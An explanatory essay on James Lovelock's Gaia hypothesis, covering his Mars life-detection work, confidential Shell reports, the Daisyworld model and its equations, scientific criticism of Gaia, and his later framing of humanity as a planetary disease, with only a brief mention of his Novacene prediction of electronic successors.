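# James Lovelock on humanity as a disease of the Earth and on AI as its successor

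## Lovelock, the Gaia hypothesis and the brightening Sun, 1965 to 1979

James Lovelock (1919–2022) was an English chemist and inventor who proposed the Gaia hypothesis, the claim that living things and their surroundings form one system that keeps the Earth fit for life. He named the system after the Greek goddess of the Earth, but in his scientific statements it has no mind or intentions. By the end of the 1980s he preferred to call the idea a theory, and Gaia theory has been its usual name since.

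Lovelock's views on humanity and AI look hard to reconcile. From the 1980s he described humanity as a disease of the planet. Then, in *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that electronic beings able to design themselves would replace humans as the leading intelligence on Earth. He welcomed them, since they would share our need for a cool planet and help to keep it cool. He called these beings cyborgs, although they would contain no human flesh. Electronic life is a clearer term, with organic life for the carbon-based kind, including humans. AI succession means the replacement of humans by artificial intelligences as the leading beings on Earth. The Novacene is the age in which electronic life would lead. It would follow the Anthropocene, the age of human power over the planet, which Lovelock dated from Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712. Ideas he formed before he held either view partly explain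 how he could hold both.

Lovelock's training was partly medical. After a chemistry degree at Manchester, he took a doctorate in medicine in 1948 with a thesis on disinfecting air, and he worked for about twenty years at the National Institute for Medical Research in London. The Science Museum Group's *Lovelock, James Ephraim 1919* places him at the Common Cold Research Unit in Salisbury for five of those years. The president of the Royal Society (2022), in his tribute, mentioned Lovelock's work on how respiratory infections spread and on freezing organic matter. Lovelock drew on this medical background when he later treated environmental damage as illness in the Earth system, a practice he called planetary medicine.

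In 1957 Lovelock invented the electron capture detector, a small device that picks up chemicals at far lower concentrations than earlier instruments could. It revealed pesticide residues all over the world, and he used it to find chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, in the air over the Atlantic. From 1964 he worked independently for clients including NASA and Shell, and the Gaia hypothesis came out of his work for those two.

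### The atmosphere as a sign of life

In the early 1960s NASA was planning to look for life on Mars, and Lovelock advised its Jet Propulsion Laboratory on instruments. Most of the proposed experiments involved landing an automatic laboratory to test the soil for microbes, or for the chemicals that organisms on Earth contain. Lovelock (1979) recalled in *A new look at life on Earth* that he began to wonder whether tests designed around life on Earth would detect life on Mars. When colleagues asked what he would do instead, he said he would look for a reduction in entropy.

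Entropy is, roughly, disorder. Living things keep their own entropy low by taking in high-quality energy and materials and discarding heat and waste. Flames and eddies in a stream do something similar, so this definition of life was too broad to build an instrument on, but it suggested looking for the waste. Organisms across a whole planet need something to carry in raw materials and carry away waste, and only the oceans and the air can do this. Life should therefore alter the composition of the air. Mars has no oceans, so any Martian life would have to use the atmosphere, and a chemical analysis of the air would work from any landing site.

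Lovelock developed the test with Dian Hitchcock, who had come to the laboratory to compare the various proposals for detecting life. They tried it out on the Earth, where they already knew the answer. The clearest sign is the presence of oxygen together with methane, because in sunlight the two react:

CH₄ + 2O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O

Left to itself, such a mixture loses its methane within years. The amount in the air nevertheless held roughly steady, so something had to be adding methane, at least a thousand million tons a year on Lovelock's estimate, and replacing two molecules of oxygen for every molecule of methane that burned. Lovelock and Margulis (1974), in *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere*, calculated how far the real air is from chemical equilibrium, the state in which every reaction has run its course. For methane the gap was a factor of about 10²⁹. They also compared the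 Earth with its neighbours, and with an estimate of what the Earth's own air would become if all life vanished. The figures are pressures in millibars, as they gave them in 1974:

| Gas | Venus | Mars | Earth | Earth with life removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 90,000 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 1,000 |
| Nitrogen | 1,000 | 0.05 | 780 | 1 |
| Oxygen | 0 | 0.1 | 210 | 1 |

Nitrogen disappears in the last column because lightning and ultraviolet light would slowly turn it into nitrate dissolved in the sea, using up most of the oxygen.

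In the mid-1960s, astronomers already had evidence that the atmosphere of Mars was mostly carbon dioxide, with no such odd mixture in it. Lovelock concluded that the planet was probably lifeless, which was unwelcome news to the people funding the search. Scientists still use his method, and looking for signs of life in the spectra of planets around other stars is now standard. An obituary in Scientific American calls it the Lovelock test.

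All this supports the claim that life makes the air what it is. The claim that life also regulates the air, keeping it in a state that suits living things, is much larger, and Lovelock admitted that the two were far apart. He developed part of the argument from the first to the second while working for an oil company.

### The reports for Shell

In September 1965 the US Congress dropped the first programme for exploring Mars. Lovelock wrote in 1979 that Shell Research invited him in 1966 to consider the global effects of air pollution, but DeSmog's *The Lovelock Papers* (2026), which draws on his papers at the Science Museum, dates the commission to the late summer of 1965. The commission came from Victor Rothschild, the chairman of Shell Research, and led to four confidential reports between June 1966 and the end of 1968.

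In the first, Lovelock wrote of "the almost certain fact that the climate is worsening" and named the burning of fuel as the probable cause. By "worsening" he meant either warming or cooling. Temperatures had risen between 1850 and 1950, which scientists usually attributed to extra carbon dioxide. But newer research showed a fall, perhaps because particles formed from sulphur pollution were shading the surface. Fossil fuel could be to blame in either case, depending on the mix of fuels and how much people cleaned up the smoke.

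The second report, of November 1966, matters more for what came later. In it Lovelock treated life and the atmosphere as parts of one system, and warned that even a small disturbance might cause "a temporary irreversible step of great magnitude". He therefore had both the idea of a living system that includes the air and the fear that it might jump to a different state three years before he presented Gaia to other scientists. In the third report he called the possible consequences unpleasant enough to justify more research. In the fourth he considered remedies, including geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate, though he told Rothschild that the attempt was "rash" given the problem's complexity.

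Rothschild reprimanded Lovelock in November 1966 for sharing information with Shell staff outside his immediate circle, and early the next year forbade him to discuss the subject with anyone outside the company. Lovelock gave a more favourable account in 1979, writing that sponsors of independent scientists rarely behave possessively and that freedom of thought is the rule. He may well have had freedom of thought, but he was not free to speak on this subject.

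DeSmog published the papers while victims of a 2021 typhoon in the Philippines were suing Shell over its part in climate change. Shell denies having had unique knowledge of the problem and points out that scientists had discussed it in public for decades. The lawsuit has no bearing on what Lovelock wrote, but it is a reason to be careful about motives. Shell helped to pay for the early work on Gaia, as Lovelock and Margulis acknowledged in print, and Sidney Epton, a Shell scientist and public relations expert, co-wrote with Lovelock the 1975 *New Scientist* article that made the idea famous. The historian Sébastien Dutreuil told DeSmog that the hypothesis was useful to the company because it encouraged people to think the Earth could deal with pollution. That seems right, but it explains Shell's support better than it explains the hypothesis, whose main argument Lovelock had already worked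 out for Mars. Lovelock also did not keep reassuring Shell. In a 1985 lecture for the company, he warned of "a change of state to one where we are no longer a favored species".

### The 1974 paper and the brightening Sun

Lovelock first presented the hypothesis in 1969, at a meeting in Princeton on the origins of life. He recalled that it appealed to only two people there, the Swedish chemist Lars Gunnar Sillén and the Boston University biologist Lynn Margulis, who was editing the proceedings. He and Margulis began working together a year later. The novelist William Golding, a neighbour in Lovelock's Wiltshire village, suggested the name Gaia.

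In their 1974 paper they defined Gaia as the living world acting as an "active adaptive control system able to maintain the Earth in homeostasis". Homeostasis is the steadiness a body maintains in, for example, its temperature and blood acidity. It depends on negative feedback, a response that opposes the change that caused it, as in a thermostat. They suspected that Gaia controlled the chemistry of air, sea and soil, acidity, and surface temperature between latitudes 45° north and south.

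To find out whether something has a control system, one can disturb it and see whether it holds steady. A person's core temperature stays constant in surroundings anywhere from 0 to 45 °C. Nobody can run that experiment on a planet, but the Sun has been running a version of it, because stars of its type grow brighter as they age. The usual round figure is 10 per cent per billion years. To see what that does to temperature, set the sunlight a planet absorbs equal to the heat it radiates into space:

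S(1 − A)/4 = σT⁴

S is the strength of sunlight at the planet's distance from the Sun. A is the albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects, which is about 0.3 for the Earth as a whole. T is the temperature at which the planet radiates, and σ is a physical constant. The 4 appears because a globe intercepts sunlight over the area of its disc but gives off heat from its whole surface, which is four times larger. For the Earth, T is about 255 K, or −18 °C, and greenhouse gases keep the surface some 33 degrees warmer. T is proportional to the fourth root of S, so 10 per cent more sunlight multiplies T by the fourth root of 1.1, about 1.024, which adds roughly 6 °C.

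This is the change before any feedback. Melting ice would increase it by exposing darker ground, and a negative feedback would reduce it. The change is less than a millionth of a degree per century, so the brightening Sun is not causing the current warming.

Over the history of life, though, the effect is large. Lovelock and Margulis put the Sun's brightening at 30 to 100 per cent over 3.5 billion years. A rate of 10 per cent per billion years gives about 40 per cent, near the bottom of their range. They calculated that, with air much like today's and a weaker Sun, the early Earth would have been at −5 to −16 °C, and colder still once snow and ice had raised its albedo. The fourth-root rule gives similar numbers. The early Earth would have been 16 degrees colder than today if the Sun has since brightened by 30 per cent, and about 32 degrees colder if it has brightened by 70 per cent. Yet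 Lovelock and Margulis read the geological record as showing that liquid water was always present and that the mean temperature never rose above 50 °C.

Something must have kept the early Earth warm when the Sun was dimmer. The obvious candidate is more greenhouse gas, and Carl Sagan and George Mullen had proposed in 1972 that microbes supplied it by producing ammonia. Lovelock and Margulis thought this explanation insufficient. If organisms produced the gas without responding to conditions, a single bad spell, or the evolution of an organism that consumed ammonia rapidly, could have started an irreversible cooling. Lovelock and Margulis concluded that life must have been able to sense unfavourable trends and counteract them.

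This last step is the weak one. A regulator would produce a long run of tolerable temperatures, but luck or ordinary geochemistry might too. The two authors left mechanisms to a later paper and did not explain how organisms could sense a trend in the climate of a whole planet. They also described the atmosphere as a "contrivance" with purposes, which invited the objection that they had tacitly assumed a designer. Lovelock conceded in *Geophysiology, the Science of Gaia* (1989) that the early wording was "sometimes poetic, rather than scientific". By then he had a candidate mechanism in a computer model called Daisyworld.

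The Sun will go on brightening. In his old age Lovelock told the journalist Bryan Appleyard, in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*, that keeping the Earth cool delays an end that nobody can prevent. If life has been holding the temperature down, this will get harder as the Sun brightens, which raises the question of who or what might help.

### People in the book of 1979

The worst pollutant that Lovelock and Margulis discussed in 1974 was oxygen. They wrote that when it first built up in the air, between one and two billion years ago, it must have destroyed a vast range of species and driven others into airless mud, where their descendants still live. Life as a whole survived and came to depend on it. To someone with that example in mind, factory smoke is unlikely to look like a threat to life in general, and Lovelock was calm about industry in 1979. He wrote that ecologists so far had no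 evidence that any human activity had reduced the total productivity of the living world. He thought environmentalists were wrong to attack the makers of CFCs and should worry more about farming. He suggested releasing CFCs on purpose, as greenhouse gases, if an ice age threatened, and called the likely harm to the ozone layer trivial by comparison. In 1987, however, governments agreed to phase out CFCs because they damage the ozone layer.

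He was less calm about people's prospects. He wrote that how much a poison harms a man depends on how well his body can break it down or excrete it, and that a living planet might likewise absorb some of the carbon dioxide from fuel. But it might also respond with a change of climate that was "good for the biosphere as a whole but bad for man as a species". Much of his later pessimism is already in that clause. The warning is still milder than what he had told Shell in 1966. Confidentiality may explain the difference, or he may have grown more confident since then that life would compensate.

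His other suggestion about people was more hopeful. In their 1975 article, quoted in the University of Bath's *Remembering James Lovelock*, he and Epton wrote that in man Gaia has "the equivalent of a central nervous system". He set out the argument in the book, warning that it was the most speculative part of the hypothesis. He proposed that intelligence is the ability to answer questions correctly. By that standard even an oven thermostat has a little, since it can answer whether the oven is too hot. The system that controls human body temperature has far more, and still works without consciousness. Gaia's regulation, if it exists, would be automatic in the same way. Conscious creatures can also anticipate. A tree sheds its leaves by inherited instruction, whereas a person flying to New Zealand in July packs warm clothes because other people have learned about the seasons there and passed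 the knowledge on.

Humans could therefore give the system a foresight it had never had. Lovelock's examples were holding off an ice age with CFCs and deflecting an asteroid with hydrogen bombs. He wrote of Gaia, "She is now through us awake and aware of herself." This does not require Gaia to have a mind of its own, because all the awareness he describes belongs to people.

The comparison is imperfect because people, unlike nerve cells, have careers and go to war with one another. Lovelock recognized this. He wrote that humans were not yet a truly collective species and that their destiny might be to become tame, giving up tribe and nation to belong to something larger. He also rejected the idea that people were the planet's owners or stewards and preferred to call them partners in "a very democratic entity".

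Lovelock also did not think the role had to be ours. He wrote that humans were perhaps not the first species to fill it, "nor possibly the last", and suggested the great sea mammals as another candidate. A sperm whale has a far larger brain than a human and may think in ways we cannot follow. But it cannot build what it thinks of, because it lacks tools and a permanent store of knowledge, both of which the electronic life he predicted forty years later would have.

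## Daisyworld and the dispute over whether life regulates the planet, 1981 to the present

Lovelock and Margulis had claimed that life holds the Earth's temperature and chemistry steady, but they had not explained how this regulation could arise. An animal's body controls its temperature because natural selection favoured ancestors that did it well. In the early 1980s evolutionary biologists pointed out that a planet could not have developed such control in the same way. Lovelock replied with a computer model of an imaginary world covered in daisies, and scientists still disagree about how much it settled.

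### The objection from natural selection

W. Ford Doolittle, a molecular biologist at Dalhousie University, found Lovelock's 1979 book charming and infuriating. He recalls thinking it "deeply wrongheaded about evolution by natural selection" and writing a review for the *New York Review of Books*, which rejected it. Margulis, whose own theory he was attacking, helped him publish it in *CoEvolution Quarterly* in 1981 under the title "Is Nature Really Motherly?", and she and Lovelock replied there. Richard Dawkins, the Oxford biologist who wrote *The Selfish Gene*, made much the same argument in three pages of *The Extended Phenotype* (1982).

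Natural selection needs a population whose members vary in ways that affect how many offspring they leave, and whose offspring resemble their parents. The Earth belongs to no such population and has no offspring. Dawkins remarked that for selection to have produced a self-regulating planet, the universe would have to contain many dead planets whose regulation had failed. Even that would not be enough unless the successful planets reproduced. Doolittle (2025), in *Darwinizing Gaia*, still considers the lack of reproduction the main problem with Lovelock's version of Gaia.

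Natural selection among organisms on the planet did not seem to explain regulation either. If a plant spends energy on releasing a gas that improves the climate for every organism, a mutant that saves the energy enjoys the same climate and leaves more seeds. Its descendants take over and the gas disappears. Biologists call this kind of mutant a cheat. NZ Skeptics (1991) summarized the objection by saying that Gaia seemed to require some organisms to limit their own reproduction for the good of the community.

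This is a strong argument against the Gaia of 1974, which Lovelock and Margulis had described as homeostasis "by and for the biosphere". But it assumes that an organism must give something up to regulate the planet, which is often not the case. Oxygen is a waste product of photosynthesis, so a plant cannot save energy by photosynthesising without making it. Lenton (2025) writes in *The evolution of Gaia(s)* that a consensus formed in response to the critics that Gaia must rest mainly on such by-products. This removes most of the problem of cheats, but it doesn't explain why the waste of millions of species should add up to a stable climate rather than a ruinous one.

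### Daisyworld

Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, took up that question with Daisyworld, a model planet simple enough to calculate. It has no clouds and almost no greenhouse effect. Its only plants are white daisies, which reflect more sunlight than bare ground, and black daisies, which reflect less. The daisies' growth rate depends only on temperature, which they in turn affect.

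Let W and B be the shares of the planet under white and black daisies, and x the share that is bare. Each population grows in proportion to its size and to the room left:

dW/dt = W(xβ − γ)

dB/dt = B(xβ − γ)

x = 1 − W − B

Here γ is the death rate, 0.3 in the original runs, and β is the growth rate, which depends on the local temperature T of the daisies in question:

β = 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − T)²

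Growth is therefore fastest at 22.5 °C and stops at 5 °C and at 40 °C. Bare ground reflects half the light that falls on it, white daisies three quarters and black daisies one quarter, so the albedo of the whole planet is

A = 0.5x + 0.75W + 0.25B

The planet's average temperature, Te in degrees Celsius, follows from the same energy balance as the Earth's:

SL(1 − A) = σ(Te + 273)⁴

S is 917 watts per square metre, and L is the brightness of the sun, with a standard value of 1. S is already an average over the whole surface, so the equation does not need the 4 used for the Earth. S is more than two and a half times what the Earth receives, because Daisyworld has a paler surface and no greenhouse gases to warm it.

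The last equation gives the local temperature of a patch with albedo a:

T = Te + 20(A − a)

A patch darker than average is warmer than average. The number 20 measures how poorly heat spreads between patches. If it were zero, the whole planet would be the same temperature.

At a luminosity of 1, the bare planet absorbs 458.5 watts per square metre and has a temperature of 26.9 °C. If a few seeds of each colour germinate, the white daisies are 5 degrees cooler than the average, at 21.9 °C, and grow at almost the maximum rate. The black daisies are at 31.9 °C, where the growth rate β is only 0.71. The white daisies therefore spread faster and cool the planet.

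The cooling stops when both populations are steady. This requires xβ = γ for each colour, so both must have the same growth rate, β. Since the growth curve is symmetrical, the white daisies must be as far below 22.5 °C as the black ones are above it. The gap between them is 20 × (0.75 − 0.25), or 10 degrees, so white is at 17.5 °C and black at 27.5 °C. At both temperatures β is 1 − 0.003265 × 25 = 0.918. The bare share, x, is then 0.3/0.918 = 0.327, and daisies cover the other 0.673. Wood, Ackland and colleagues give the same growth rate and cover in *Daisyworld* (2008), a review of 25 years of work on the model.

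The two remaining equations, 17.5 = Te + 20(A − 0.75) and the energy balance, give A = 0.533 and Te = 21.8 °C. As a check, a planet with that albedo absorbs 917 × 0.467 = 428 watts per square metre, and a surface radiates that much at 294.8 K, which is 21.8 °C. This albedo requires white daisies on 40 per cent of the surface and black daisies on 27 per cent. Watson and Lovelock also had a more exact formula for local temperature, using fourth powers, which gives 22.0 °C.

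The same steps work for a dimmer or a brighter sun:

| Luminosity | Bare planet | With daisies | White cover | Black cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.6 °C | 24.6 °C | 12% | 55% |
| 1.0 | 26.9 °C | 21.8 °C | 40% | 27% |
| 1.2 | 40.9 °C | 20.1 °C | 58% | 10% |

As the sun brightens by half, a planet without daisies warms by 30 degrees, while one with daisies cools by more than 4. It cools because each colour of daisy stays at a fixed local temperature while the white daisies, which are cooler, make up a growing share. Watson and Lovelock proved that this cooling must happen whenever the two colours coexist, and called the result surprising.

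Daisyworld's regulation fails suddenly when the sun becomes too bright. Wood and colleagues put the range in which black and white daisies both survive at luminosities from 0.75 to 1.38. Above that range only the white daisies survive, until they die out at about 1.56, with the original parameter values, and the planet jumps from roughly 31 °C to 62 °C. The bare ground is then too hot for seedlings, so the daisies cannot return until luminosity falls to about 1.22. Lovelock had warned Shell in 1966 of an irreversible step of this kind, which his equations now produced.

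### What the model proves

Daisyworld shows that a living planet could regulate itself without foresight or competition with other planets. The daisies keep the temperature steady without aiming to, because each grows where conditions suit it best.

Doolittle was still unconvinced, and wrote in his 2024 book that the regulation was "baked in". He has a point, because a black daisy in the cold warms both itself and the planet, so the trait that helps the plant also helps the other daisies. Wood and colleagues call this a special case that is not especially common in nature. A tree that takes carbon dioxide out of the air gains no advantage over its neighbours from the resulting change in climate.

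Watson and Lovelock had tried to answer this objection in the original paper. They supposed that warm air rising from black daisies formed white clouds above them, so that black daisies cooled the planet while staying warmer than white ones. The white daisies went extinct, and the temperature remained stable, although below the optimum. They attributed the stability to the shape of the growth curve. Whichever way living things push the temperature, they eventually push it beyond what suits them, which slows their growth and weakens the push. Every organism grows best at some intermediate temperature, so the argument is fairly general.

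Regulation in Daisyworld depends on the daisies' preferred temperature staying fixed. In 1991 the modeller Keeling introduced a plant he called kudzu, which was as dark as the black daisies but grew best at 33 °C. It displaced the black daisies and heated the planet until the white daisies died, and then all remaining life died. In 1998 Robertson and Robinson let the daisies' preferred temperature drift towards the prevailing one. Even slow adaptation weakened regulation, because organisms that can adapt to any temperature have no need to change it. Lenton and Lovelock objected that such daisies could flourish near absolute zero. When they set physical limits on adaptation, regulation returned. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) then found that random mutation of the daisies' colour, followed by natural selection, could widen the range of regulation.

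Cheats mattered less than Dawkins had expected. Lovelock added grey daisies, which grew faster because they spent no energy making pigment. They did well when the temperature was already ideal and dwindled when it was not, and the planet stayed regulated. In 2006, Wood and colleagues ran a harsher test by letting colour and preferred temperature evolve together. Dark daisies that liked heat spread whenever daisies were abundant, which made the climate less suitable for daisies and reduced their population. Patches that happened to be free of the dark daisies then recovered and expanded. Life survived, but the temperature rose and fell over hundreds of generations.

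In a variant of Daisyworld relevant to human land use, von Bloh and colleagues put the daisies on a grid and made random squares permanently infertile. Temperature regulation hardly suffered until about 41 per cent of the squares were barren. At that point the remaining vegetation began to break up into islands, and regulation steadily failed as more squares became barren.

All these results concern imaginary planets, and Watson and Lovelock themselves called any extrapolation to the Earth "rather tenuous". Whether the Earth works in a similar way depends on how real organisms affect its temperature.

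### How life cools the real Earth

The best candidate is rock weathering. Rain absorbs carbon dioxide and becomes slightly acidic, the acid dissolves silicate rock, and rivers carry the products to the sea, where organisms build them into shells that end up as limestone. Leaving out the intermediate steps, the reaction is

CaSiO₃ + CO₂ → CaCO₃ + SiO₂

Volcanoes return carbon dioxide to the air, and over long periods weathering has to remove it as fast as they supply it, or the gas would build up or run out. Roots and soil microbes help rock dissolve by filling the soil with carbon dioxide, releasing acids, splitting the rock and holding water against it. If living things make weathering easier, the two rates balance with less carbon dioxide in the air, and the planet is cooler.

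Field evidence supports the idea that plants speed up the weathering of rock. Moulton, West and Berner (2000) compared neighbouring patches of Icelandic basalt, some bare and some under trees, and found that calcium and magnesium came out of the rock two to five times faster where plants grew. Estimates of the effect on the whole planet are much less certain. Schwartzman and Volk (1989), in *Biotic enhancement of weathering and the habitability of Earth*, calculated that a lifeless Earth would be about 15 °C warmer than today if life speeds up weathering tenfold, and about 45 °C warmer if life speeds it up a thousandfold.

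Walker, Hays and Kasting proposed in 1981 that weathering would regulate the planet's temperature even without organisms. A warmer planet has more rain and faster chemical reactions, so weathering removes more carbon dioxide, and on a colder planet it removes less. On this account geochemistry holds the temperature steady, and life lowers the level at which it settles. Watson and Lovelock suggested that organisms play a more active part. If warmth lets life spread towards the poles, and life removes carbon dioxide, then warming should increase the removal. Both processes could be at work, and they are hard to tell apart in the geological record. Either way, the response takes hundreds of thousands of years, which is too slow to counter present-day warming.

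Forests also cool the ground by evaporating water. A tropical forest that gives off four millimetres of water a day uses about 110 watts per square metre to evaporate it. That heat is released higher up when the vapour condenses, so the planet cools only if more heat then escapes to space or if the clouds reflect more sunlight. Forests have a net cooling effect in the Amazon but not in the far north, where dark conifers cover snow that would otherwise reflect sunlight. When Bala and colleagues (2007) removed all the world's forests in a climate model, the loss of tropical trees caused warming, but the planet overall ended up slightly cooler, even after they counted the carbon dioxide from the lost trees. Forests are therefore good evidence that life affects climate, but not that it consistently cools the planet.

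The mechanism most closely associated with Lovelock involves sulphur. Many marine algae produce dimethyl sulphide, a gas that turns into fine particles in the air, on which water vapour condenses to form clouds. Charlson, Lovelock, Andreae and Warren proposed in 1987 that warmer, sunnier seas would lead algae to release more of the gas, and that the extra particles would make clouds whiter, which would cool the sea. Early evidence from Cape Grim in Tasmania was encouraging, as cloud-forming particles there rose and fell with the seasons in step with the algae's sulphur products.

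Quinn and Bates (2011), in *The case against climate regulation via oceanic phytoplankton sulphur emissions*, examined each link in the loop and concluded that algae probably do not control cloud formation in this way. Many of the particles that seed clouds come from sea salt and from organic matter thrown up by bursting bubbles, and the number of particles changes little when the amount of the gas changes. Few would now say the loop regulates the climate, but the gas does seed some clouds, and Lenton still uses it as an example of a by-product whose local effects might feed back on the organisms that make it.

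### Weak and strong Gaia

James Kirchner, an Earth scientist at Berkeley, pointed out in *The Gaia hypothesis: can it be tested?* (1989) that much of the argument had been about different claims with the same name, and he separated five of them. Influential Gaia holds only that life has a large effect on the planet. Coevolutionary Gaia adds that life and its surroundings shape each other over time. Homeostatic Gaia holds that the influence of life is mainly stabilising. Teleological Gaia holds that life regulates the planet for its own benefit, and optimising Gaia that it makes conditions as good for life as they can be. Kirchner complained that scientists had accepted the weak versions long before Lovelock, and that evidence for these was repeatedly used to support the strong ones. *Gaia as Solaris* (Janković, Katić and Ćirković, 2022) considers the most extreme case, a conscious biosphere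 capable of intentional action, like the ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, though nobody claims that the Earth has one.

Kirchner also argued that feedbacks involving life can amplify a change in climate as well as dampen it. Ice cores show that the air held less carbon dioxide and methane during ice ages than in the warm periods between them. Organisms affect the levels of both gases, and the drop in each deepened the cold.

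The most thorough attack came from Toby Tyrrell, an oceanographer at Southampton, in *On Gaia* (2013). He tested the hypothesis against the record of the Earth's climate and chemistry and concluded that it failed. Ice ages cover productive land with ice, and a shortage of usable nitrogen limits plant growth over much of the land and sea even though most of the air is nitrogen. Neither would be expected if life kept the planet favorable to itself. Tyrrell accepted that life and the environment evolve together but rejected the rest of the hypothesis. He also argued that the Earth's long history of habitable temperatures is weak evidence of regulation, because intelligent observers can only exist on a planet that has stayed habitable long enough to produce them.

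Tyrrell's evidence counts heavily against optimising Gaia but less against homeostatic Gaia, since a rough thermostat could allow ice ages and still prevent the oceans from boiling. Lenton now defends something close to the homeostatic version. He writes that life has sometimes destabilised the planet and that the planet's regulation is at best less precise than an animal's, but that conditions for life have improved on average, a trend he therefore needs to explain.

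### Selection by persistence

One explanation came unexpectedly from Doolittle, who began to argue in 2014 that natural selection might work on things that never reproduce, provided that some last longer than others. Doolittle's *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia* (2019) applied this idea to all of life, treated as a single clade (one ancestor and all its descendants).

Doolittle compares early life to a tank of dividing cells. At any moment many cells are competing to be the ancestor of every later cell in the tank, and one of them will be. In the same way, the last common ancestor of everything now alive must have had rivals, whose descendants all died out. He thinks it won partly because its descendants became diverse and widespread, could eat one another and could exchange genes. These properties of the whole clade made it hard to wipe out. He now finds the case for Gaia more compelling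 than he once did, but he claims only to have made it consistent with Darwinism, not to have shown that it is true.

Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, allow that differential survival can count as a kind of selection, but argue that it still leaves Gaia open to the main evolutionary objections. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), who support Gaia, think Doolittle is solving the wrong problem. In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, they say that a theory of the planet has to be consistent with natural selection but need not follow from it, just as nobody derives the weather from quantum mechanics. They also complain that his account explains little about the environment. That is the more serious gap, because a clade that is hard to kill may survive a changing climate without helping to stabilize it.

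In *Selection for Gaia across Multiple Scales* (2018), Lenton and five colleagues drew on another mechanism, sequential selection, which needs only one planet. The planet passes through different arrangements of life and climate, and because stable ones last longer, it is probably in a stable one at any given time. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, demonstrated the principle in the late 1940s with a machine that kept reconfiguring itself until it reached a stable state.

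For things to improve, the system also needs some memory, which on Earth consists of the species that survive each upheaval. Lenton illustrates the effect with a gas molecule moving at random through a row of connected boxes, each larger than the last. The molecule is most likely to be in the largest box, because most of the available positions are there. Large, diverse biospheres correspond to large boxes. There are more ways to form such a biosphere, and a newly evolved species is less likely to overturn it. Biospheres therefore tend to become larger and more diverse, but there are exceptions, and life can also shrink its own box, for instance by freezing the planet.

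Cheats remain a possible weak point in the Gaia hypothesis. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* (Boyle, 2025) describes models in which groups of organisms that recycle a scarce, essential element outlast groups that do not, even though cheats do better within each group. Janković and colleagues add that cheating may be possible only for a limited time. They compare Gaia to the bacteria that moved into other cells long ago and became permanent parts of them.

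### Gaia on model planets

If stability is a statistical tendency, it can be tested by simulating many planets. Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018) did this in *Gaian bottlenecks and planetary habitability maintained by evolving model biospheres*, using a model called ExoGaia. Each planet has its own set of gases, some warming and some cooling, and a fixed network of chemical reactions that turn one gas into another. Microbes consume one gas and excrete another, and they mutate. Without life, more than 70 per cent of the planets would become too hot to live on.

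Under suitable conditions the microbes generally prevented this. How often they succeeded depended heavily on the planet's chemistry, and the planets fell into five classes. On some, life went through a bottleneck in which it either died out quickly or survived indefinitely, and the same planet could end up either way. The model omitted temperature-dependent weathering so that any regulation had to come from the microbes, and it kept the star's brightness constant.

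Arthur and Nicholson (2023), in *A Gaian Habitable Zone*, built a model in which species also help and harm one another directly. Each species is equally likely to warm or cool the planet, and does so by a random amount. All species have the same ideal temperature, 100 units, which never changes, so conditions can improve only if life changes the planet. In one experiment the temperature without life was 105, far enough from the ideal to cut the interactions between species to 14 per cent of their full strength.

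The two researchers averaged the results of 1,000 runs. After 100,000 generations, about 9 per cent of the biospheres with a lifeless temperature of 105 had gone extinct, compared with 3 per cent where the lifeless temperature was already ideal. Among the survivors, the share at or below the ideal temperature kept rising. The extinction of badly regulated biospheres could not explain the whole rise, so some planets must have switched from a hot state to a cool one, as sequential selection with memory predicts. Lenton reports that related models also tend to counteract a slow worsening of outside conditions, which is the problem the brightening Sun poses.

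The old objection applies less to these models than to Daisyworld, because nobody chose species with the right properties in advance. But the models still differ greatly from the Earth. Their species have random effects on temperature, whereas the effects of real species depend on chemistry and could mostly work against regulation.

### The version that a prediction about machines would need

Lovelock later predicted that electronic life would need a cool Earth and would therefore have a use for the living system that keeps it cool. This prediction depends on homeostatic Gaia, at least for temperature. Living things must keep the Earth much cooler than it would otherwise be, and must go on doing so as the Sun brightens. Influential Gaia is too weak to support the prediction, because life could affect the climate by warming it. The planet does not have to be an organism or suit life as well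 as possible. Nor does it matter how the regulation evolved, so the prediction could hold even if Dawkins was right about natural selection.

The evidence that life cools the planet is fairly good and comes mostly from weathering. The evidence that life also adjusts the cooling as conditions change is weaker, because the chemistry of rain and rock may do that on its own. If so, the planet's temperature would still be regulated after the loss of all life, but it would settle, over hundreds of thousands of years, at a level perhaps 15 °C or perhaps 45 °C higher. Whether that would be a problem for a machine depends on what the machine is made of and whether it could cool the planet some other way.

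## Humanity described as a disease of the planet, 1986 to 2009

In 1979 Lovelock suggested that people might become the nervous system of the living planet. Over the next thirty years he came to describe them as its disease, though he never quite gave up the earlier hope. Gaia theory makes the comparison with disease tempting, because if the Earth regulates its temperature as a body does, that regulation can also fail, and someone should know how to treat it.

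### From hypochondria to planetary medicine

Lovelock first used the medical comparison to advise calm. Lovelock (1986), in *Geophysiology*, likened public alarm about the environment to the fright of someone who reads a medical textbook and recognises every symptom. In this comparison, the textbooks were forecasts of nuclear winter and acid rain. He did not think these dangers were imaginary, but said it was hard to tell whether the symptoms announced a disaster or were "no more than the growing pains of the world". He added that hypochondria often masks a real disease other than the one the patient has in mind.

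People worried about their health see a physician rather than a biochemist, and Lovelock thought the Earth needed a physician too, since climatologists and chemists each understood only part of it. He proposed a new profession of planetary medicine, based on geophysiology, his name for the study of the Earth as one working system. Its first practitioners would have to rely on guesswork and experience, as early doctors did. He offered them the Renaissance physician Paracelsus's rule that the dose makes the poison, and used it against environmentalists who wanted no pollution at all. He also suggested asking how much tropical forest people could clear before harming the climate, much as doctors had learned from accidents how much burned skin a patient can survive.

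The same paper has his most exact definition of planetary health. The health of a self-regulating system is "its capacity to resist perturbation", together with how quickly and smoothly it returns to normal. He illustrated this with a Daisyworld where rabbits ate the daisies and foxes ate the rabbits. Four catastrophes each killed 40 per cent of the daisies as the sun slowly brightened. The temperature recovered each time, but less easily as the sun grew hotter and the daisies approached the limit of what they could do.

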